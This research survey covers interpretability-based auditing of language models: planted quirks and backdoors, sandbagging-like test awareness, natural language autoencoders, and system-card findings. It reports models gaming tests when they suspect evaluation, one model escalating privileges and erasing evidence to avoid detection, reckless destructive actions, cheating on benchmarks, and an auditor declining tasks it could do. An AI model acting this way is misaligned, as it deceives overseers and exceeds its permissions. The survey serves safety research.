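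RelP helped the agent identify the facts in a rule more than it helped it predict answers. When the models gave no explanation, RelP raised the agent's score for naming the right facts, which combines precision and recall, from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four facts, that score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, while prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-fact rule is a tree with 15 branching points, and ten examples can't settle all the thresholds. That might not matter to an auditor. If a model breaks policy more readily when logging is off, knowing that logging matters is more useful to her than knowing the exact threshold for the risk score.

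More examples can partly replace the tool. With only three examples, RelP scored about ten points higher than the examples alone when explanations were missing or false. Its lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

### Facts that matter and facts that are merely present

One model answered yes to used cars and no to new ones. For a used white BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest (7.85), closely followed by price (6.82). The logit lens showed mostly the word "yes" and punctuation. A filtered list of SAE features included some for condition, but also some for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. Nothing in that list showed the agent that the answer depended on condition rather than brand.

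Zhong and colleagues measured this difference across 80 car models. They scored each fact with each tool, then calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was scored and how much additional variation depended on whether the hidden rule used that fact.

| Tool | Explained by which fact it is | Further explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
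| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The gradient methods track which facts drive the decision. The logit lens and most of the SAE readings mainly track which facts the input mentions, and these readings hardly change from one hidden rule to another. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the researchers matched features to facts by searching the feature labels for words such as "price", which missed any useful feature with a poor label or none. An agent reading the labels would face the same problem, though.

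Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found something similar with larger models and open-ended text. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30. A predictor agent had to judge in advance whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

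An agent may also cite a tool's output without benefiting from it. In Yoo (2026), *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, an agent built on a small language model wrote reports on 60 policy passages and could cite readings from inside another model. It cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence per report, and still cited 9.65 when Yoo secretly swapped in readings from a different passage. Many of the reports with swapped readings were mostly correct because the agent could read the passage itself. The amount of internal evidence cited in an audit report therefore shows little about whether the evidence helped.

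### How far *Pando* generalises

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This worry seems reasonable for circuit tracing, which is meant to trace causes. It is less convincing for SAEs, because theirs came from a general-purpose Gemma model, where a feature meaning "this car gets 32 miles per gallon or less, so say yes" would have served no purpose. A tendency to criticise AI laws is closer to an ordinary concept, and an SAE did help the *AuditBench* agent find such a tendency. Results from small models with ten labelled facts per input can't show how well the tools would find flaws of that kind.

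The researchers looked for a better way to use the tools by having Claude Code try 78 versions of the agent over about 25 hours. The best version beat RelP by only one or two points, and adding SAE features, attention weights or probes didn't help.

*Pando* differs most from a real audit in using fixed examples. An auditor who could choose her own inputs would change "used" to "new", leave everything else alone, and see the answer flip. She would then know what an auditor using RelP has to infer from the model's internals. *Pando* rules this out to isolate what a tool adds to a given set of answers, so it doesn't show whether a tool adds anything when the auditor can run experiments.

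### A blinded audit by queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026) gave an AI auditor that freedom in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, a study of 19,435 patients, to train eight models that predict death, or the combined outcome of death or needing care, within six months. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each model, 24 in total.

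| Flaw | What they changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Lowered the predicted risk for patients with two or three characteristics | Women with hemianopia (loss of half the visual field) |
| Reversed effect | Made a known risk factor appear protective | Drowsiness on arrival |
| Implausible step | Added a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary point | Higher risk above age 69 |

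The groups and steps changed the prediction by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which would lower a 50% risk to 27% or raise it to 73%. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the audited model's predictions for any patients GPT-6 Astra made up. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

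The auditor found the planted flaw in all three runs on 23 of the 24 models (96%). It missed the flaw in all three runs on the remaining model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. It listed the flaw first in all but one of the 69 successful runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. The auditor's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a kind that nobody had described.

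The auditor raised many more false alarms than its detection rate might suggest. It reported 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, typically a step of 0.15, which would change a risk of 50% to about 54%. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. The order of the list did not help there, because the first item passed the check in only six runs.

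Someone deciding whether a hospital can use the model would have to sort through all of this, but she could test each complaint with a few more queries, as Liu and Yang's program did.

### What the weights added

Liu and Yang also let the auditor see the weights of two neural networks, but neither had a planted bug. With the weights, the auditor's written approximations of these networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. This tests how well the auditor could describe a model, so it leaves open whether weights help an auditor find a flaw.

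Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compared audits with and without access to a network's weights, using simulated patients. They planted a bias in one network by training it on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three with predictions only. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without them. It also recovered planted relationships in all 39 runs on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and the 12 runs without access to the weights were as accurate as the others.

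Being able to run calculations made the difference. When the auditor had to read the weights as text with no tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. The wording of its instructions also mattered. With a one-sentence instruction and no tool, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually saying that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions, it declined none of 24. How the auditor is instructed can therefore also distort a comparison, if one condition gets better instructions.

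Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested weight reading on networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without running any code and named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. With at most 150 queries and no weights, it found all five flaws it was tested on, which were ignored rules and shifted thresholds, and was usually much faster than when it read weights. When reading weights, it cleared only two of five sound networks without being forced to answer. But access to the weights let it repair the flaws it found, typically by changing three of a network's 433 parameters, which it can't do with queries alone.

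These networks have between eight and 25 inputs, so a few hundred well-chosen queries can cover a lot of their behaviour. Internal access should help more when looking for a secret trigger in a language model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained versions of a small language model to write code that contacts the wrong web address whenever a secret phrase appears. A script summarised how each version's weights differed from the original's, and GPT-6 Astra read the one-page summary. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor and only seven of 320 clean ones.

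Bulut then compared the weight summary with a test that needs little compute. It ran the original and the new version on six ordinary tasks, without the secret phrase, and listed the words that the new version had become more likely to write. Reading this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47. The training had made the wrong address slightly more likely even when the secret phrase was absent. The difference between 46 and the weight summary's 40 could be chance, but for models fine-tuned with small added matrices instead of changes to all the layers, this test caught 41 of 48 and the weight summary caught none.

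The less demanding test still needs the probabilities of individual words (grey-box access) and a trusted copy of the original model. Bulut didn't try either method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to hide the traces.

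## Whether planted bugs resemble natural ones

Researchers planted almost every flaw described so far, but the flaws an auditor looks for are usually accidental side effects of ordinary training. Test results might not carry over to these flaws, for two opposite reasons.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. To plant a behaviour in a language model, researchers typically train it for a short time on thousands of texts about one subject. This could leave marks in the activations that ordinary training doesn't. A tool that relies on those marks would do well on a benchmark and badly in an audit. But the same training may also leave the model incoherent or damaged, unlike anything a company would release, and a tool's failure on such a model would be weak evidence against the tool. Unless someone measures how large these effects are, both successes and failures on these benchmarks can be dismissed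 as results of the planting method.

### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms made from seven language models. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, for example about how to bake a cake. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, six were trained to play Taboo, and one was trained to express a love of cats.

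The method compares each organism with the model it was made from. The researchers ran both on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated the average difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over all texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

δ contained information about the planted subject even though the texts had nothing to do with it. The researchers turned δ into words by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token and recording which tokens came out. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted subject. The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answered everyday requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

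They then gave these readings to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models. A grader scored the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

No white-box tool in *AuditBench* came close to an advantage this large. A grade of 2 isn't demanding, since for the false-fact models it only required naming the subject. Still, an auditor who learns from one short report that a model was trained on cake recipes has a very good lead.

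Minder and colleagues treat the result mainly as a warning about model organisms. When they applied the method to chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, they found little or no trace of that training. The narrow training was still detectable when they compared an organism with the model as it was before chat tuning, even though that difference includes the effects of both kinds of training.

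They suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lies along δ with the original model's. The error on the planted texts rose in all three models they tested. The error on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so representing the subject there had been making those models' predictions worse.

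Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the trace, even at one unrelated text for every ten planted ones. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score was no longer above 2. But some models, especially a small Llama model, also absorbed the false facts less well, so part of the drop may have come from the flaw being weaker rather than better hidden.

All of this needs the original model for comparison, but an auditor who has it may not need activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding unexpected differences in behaviour between two models. An improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as one based on an SAE.

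### One quirk, seven ways to plant it

If narrow training makes a flaw easy for the tools to detect, planting the same flaw differently should change how well they perform. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small language models with about a billion parameters each.

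Six of the seven methods for planting a quirk train the model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of answers, each with and without unrelated data. The pairs are used for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer of each pair. The seventh method works the quirk into the published data from OLMo's own preference training and repeats that whole stage. This is the closest of the seven to how a natural flaw might arise, because the quirk is a small part of a large and varied dataset.

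A tool might do better on one model than another simply because the first model's quirk is stronger. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. On new test prompts, nearly all the versions had rates within six percentage points of the version trained with the integrated data.

They also made 96 models by distillation, in which an ordinary model is trained on conversations written by a model with the quirk. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

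| How the model got its quirk | Success with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Training with the quirk integrated into the original data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained separately with DPO | 6.0% |

A benchmark that used only the usual methods would have made the oracle look several times better than it is on the more realistic models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that scores may be low after distillation because the new model learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style and so never sees the odd texts that the teacher learned from.

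The results otherwise show few consistent patterns. The ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another and between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend, lowered the oracle's score substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Even replacing the submarine training data with newly generated data generally made the quirk harder to read. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences are unlikely to be noise, but the researchers had the resources to check this only for the cake quirk.

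The researchers kept prompts about food or the military out of the oracle and steering tests, so these tests measured how readable a quirk is when the prompt doesn't trigger it. An auditor who asked one of these models for dinner ideas a few times might notice, without any tool, that it often suggests pasta. The quirks are also harmless, and the models are tiny. Szablewski and colleagues changed only one late stage of training, and they expect flaws that enter earlier to be even harder to detect. If they are right, even the 10.8% figure may overstate how well the tools would detect such flaws.

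### Damaged models

The worry that planted flaws are too strange gets support from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They put the same question to a model 20 times and had a language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Their 175 questions are short and clear, and either the stakes are high or there is an obviously good answer, so a sensible model has little reason to vary. If pₖ is the share of answers in position k, the spread is

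H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e to the power of H gives the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position has an H of 0 and one effective position. If its answers split evenly between two positions, H is 0.69 and the effective number is 2.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 positions. The narrowly fine-tuned model organisms had an H 0.10 to 0.85 higher, or 1.1 to 2.3 times as many effective positions. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Hitler's biography, and other researchers had reported that it adopted his persona. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

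The premise of an auditing game is that the model has a definite flaw for the investigator to describe. If a model changes its identity from one answer to the next, a muddled explanation might be accurate. I would not extend this to every benchmark, because these organisms come mostly from research on how misalignment spreads, and none is from *AuditBench*. The two least coherent ones had also lost 20 and 16 points on a mathematics test, so they may just be less capable overall. Adding harmless data restored normal coherence in the two politically slanted models on which Graham and colleagues tried it.

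Wang and colleagues checked two auditing benchmarks for damage of this kind. They compared 80 *Pando* models that give no explanations with the original Gemma. The *Pando* models scored 85.7% as well as Gemma in ordinary conversation. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell it from Gemma's. The researchers then trained new models on the same hidden rules with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. They ran nine interpretability tools on both sets of models.

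The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the validation scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in how its results changed. The lens may therefore have done poorly in *Pando* partly because of the state of the models. Among 19 of Szablewski's OLMo models, the lens also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). If narrow training only made flaws easier to read, the lens should have done worse on those models.

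For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models based on a small Llama model. Each had one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to question the model or request a reading from an interpretability tool. One of these tools was the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

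Validation scores correlated with how much the tools revealed, but the direction depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens showed a larger number of relevant words for the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but fewer for the gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). The tools' value to the auditor also varied by bias, as all three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, while honesty steering lowered the auditor's score for the age bias by 0.21 on the five-point scale.

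These are correlations, and with opposite signs they can't tell a benchmark designer whether damage has made a particular test too easy or too hard. The safer course is to damage the model less. Wang and colleagues do this by averaging the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(flawed)

In one model with the age bias, the bias was still as frequent at q = 0.8 but became too weak at 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's.

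They advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Even without mixing, their medical models had almost none of the activation traces that Minder and colleagues found, so narrow training evidently leaves such traces often but not always.

### Whether the behaviour took hold

A planted flaw can also be too weak to make a fair test. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this in *AuditBench* by running each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. A language model rated how strongly the behaviour appeared in each conversation, out of 10. All 56 models had a larger share of conversations rated 5 or higher than the original Llama did.

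Kane and colleagues used a stricter standard to choose models for their own experiments, and they preregistered it, fixing the criteria before they saw the results. Only seven of 13 models passed.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Kane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B |
| Models checked | 56, covering 14 behaviours and four kinds of training | 13, one per behaviour, trained on conversations and then with KTO against confessing |
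| Requirement | Behaviour stronger than in the original model | Behaviour in over 50% of responses to trigger prompts, and a gap from the original that is clearly above 20 points |
| Passed | 56 | 7 |

"Clearly" here means that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 20 points. The models that failed were those trained to defer to users, flatter them, promote themselves, favour Russia's interests, hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, and write exploitable reward functions.

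The two checks don't contradict each other. A model that shows its behaviour in 30% of responses, compared with 5% for the original, would pass Sheshadri and colleagues' check but fail Kane and colleagues'. Two of the failed behaviours, self-promotion and the preference for Russia, are subtle by design. Flattery might fail because the ordinary Qwen also flatters people.

The smaller Qwen may also have learned the behaviours less well than Llama did. *AuditBench*'s published scores come from the Llama models, to which Kane and colleagues did not apply their criteria, so the 7 of 13 figure does not justify discarding those scores. It is still a good reason to check how strong each behaviour is before blaming a tool for missing it.

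### Behaviours that nobody planted

The most direct way to find out whether the tools work on natural flaws is to test them on some. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. Karvonen and colleagues get round this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which establishes the cause of a behaviour by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. It has four steps:

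1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, over 90% of them from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Have an agent run about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
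4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One of these experiments renamed the inputs of the random-number function whose range Gemma 3 27B misstated. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9, but it rarely did so once the agent had replaced "max" and "min" with neutral names. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

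Although this explanation sounds right, many explanations are likely to be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as the answer key. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. Even the false claims have some plausibility, since the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

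They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't recur when another agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The conclusions were the same without these filters.

A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. The table shows how well each predictor separated true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

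| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions noticeably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B. Allowing more or fewer readings made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts and settings overnight. This null result is thorough by the standards of the field. Some of the researchers also helped develop the oracles and autoencoders.

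### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. From the conversation alone, the predictor estimated a 50% chance that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate to 25%.

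In another case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The autoencoder's description mentioned lists of famous streamers. Since xQc is a famous streamer, the predictor concluded that the name came from Gemma's own knowledge and that changing the default would have no effect. But changing it stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc". Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

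The autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail here because natural behaviours lack a giveaway that planted ones have. In a Taboo model, the secret word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts that the conversation doesn't explain. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. Any decent reading of Gemma's activations will mention "max", "min" and a range of numbers, whether or not the names caused the error.

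The autoencoder's descriptions almost never stated the link between cause and effect. Even a search of the whole conversation, not just the places the predictor chose, found it for only 1.2% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to the predictor's own estimate improved its score by only 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what it could already read.

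It is still unclear whether activations contain this link at all. If they do, better tools or better use of existing ones might be enough. Otherwise, investigators will need methods that examine the weights or trace calculations through the network. The study tested only tools that read activations, so it doesn't cover RelP, which did better in *Pando*.

### How much CHIVE can settle

These results are hard to compare with those for planted flaws because the task differs as well as the flaws. In an auditing game, the investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model, whereas CHIVE's predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. The tools might have done just as badly at judging the causes of a planted behaviour, or better at drawing attention to a natural one. CHIVE found the behaviours it studied without any interpretability tool, by having a model read large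 numbers of responses, and each investigation cost about $2.

Karvonen and colleagues state two other limits. First, the predictors could read the model's internals but not change them. This ruled out steering and activation patching, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Second, the highest possible score is unknown, since some results may be impossible to predict.

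The test is also limited to causes that an edit to the prompt can expose. Anyone able to query the model could make that edit and wouldn't need an interpretability tool. Auditors most want the tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. The researchers argue that failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems right for what caused the good behaviour, but reading the model's activations might still reveal whether it suspected a test, even if the reading can't show that the suspicion caused the behaviour.

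There is other evidence that success with planted causes can fail to carry over. Researchers who train models to explain themselves often plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one method gained 35 percentage points in that setting but only two on a broader set of questions.

Transfer from natural behaviours to planted hints worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour, then asked it whether its verdict on a moral dispute would change if the user hadn't given an opinion first. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The improvement didn't seem to depend on special self-knowledge, because a different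 model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well.

At least one auditing method has worked on both planted and natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues tried their limited fine-tuning on Gemma 3 27B and two comparable models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, using examples of distressed answers. Of the three, only Gemma already tended to express distress after several turns of conversation. When only 15% to 25% of the trainable weights could change, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did when all of them could, while the other two models fell well short of the levels they reached with full training. Unlike CHIVE's three tools, this method changes the model instead of reading it. Kane and colleagues also knew which behaviour to test for, because other researchers had already found Gemma's distress.

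## Plain-language readings of activations in pre-release audits

Developers also use interpretability tools on new models shortly before release, when nobody knows what flaws the models have. They publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first for which the company used such tools.

### What Anthropic looked for in its models

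Researchers wanted to know whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they found that SAE features related to evaluations became more active during the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that such features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that its misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% in one test. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models.

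The same experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions. The card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or it may check whether it is being tested as part of recognising any attempt at misuse, including attempts by real users. According to thezvi, finding out which is right should not be very hard.

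Later audits looked for other unspoken thoughts. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. Readings of its activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

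By November, Anthropic was scoring its models' awareness of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

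cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A simple black-box test suggests that the effect could be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model that reads that it is being tested may behave differently from one that merely suspects it.

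Karvonen and colleagues point out that the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 system cards hedge most of their interpretability examples because there is no known answer to compare them with. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It adds that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

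In the o3 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the Google DeepMind team's preference for proxy tasks whose success can be measured, but notes that the team has not explained how anyone would notice if such a task stopped tracking the real goal.

### Turning an activation into text and back

The readings of Mythos Preview came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under investigation:

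1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer from which h came, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training compares ĥ with h. The reconstructor learns to reduce the difference. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

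Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 0.70. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries. This penalty was the only thing that required the descriptions to be readable, and the training did not require them to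 be true.

### What the descriptions contributed for Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

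In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces influence between features supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

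They could also edit a description and observe the effect on the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a hungry animal, the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

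The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when the text is about a dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. However, they could check claims only against the text, so they could not check claims about what the model suspects.

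### Measuring awareness that the model does not mention

To look for unspoken awareness of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

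Ordinary coding sessions provided an estimate of how often the method flags a model that is not being tested. The method flagged two of 50 sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

With only two of 50 sessions flagged, the true noise floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the remark.

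The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. They checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards awareness of tests raised it in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

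Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief about being tested, because a state that registers an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. Some of the descriptions counted as showing test awareness support their objection. One called a task "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned a "GPQA-style question", both referring to well-known benchmarks. If a student pasted in an exam question, a model could recognise its style without suspecting that it was being tested. The description of the blackmail scenario as "a safety evaluation context" is harder to explain this way.

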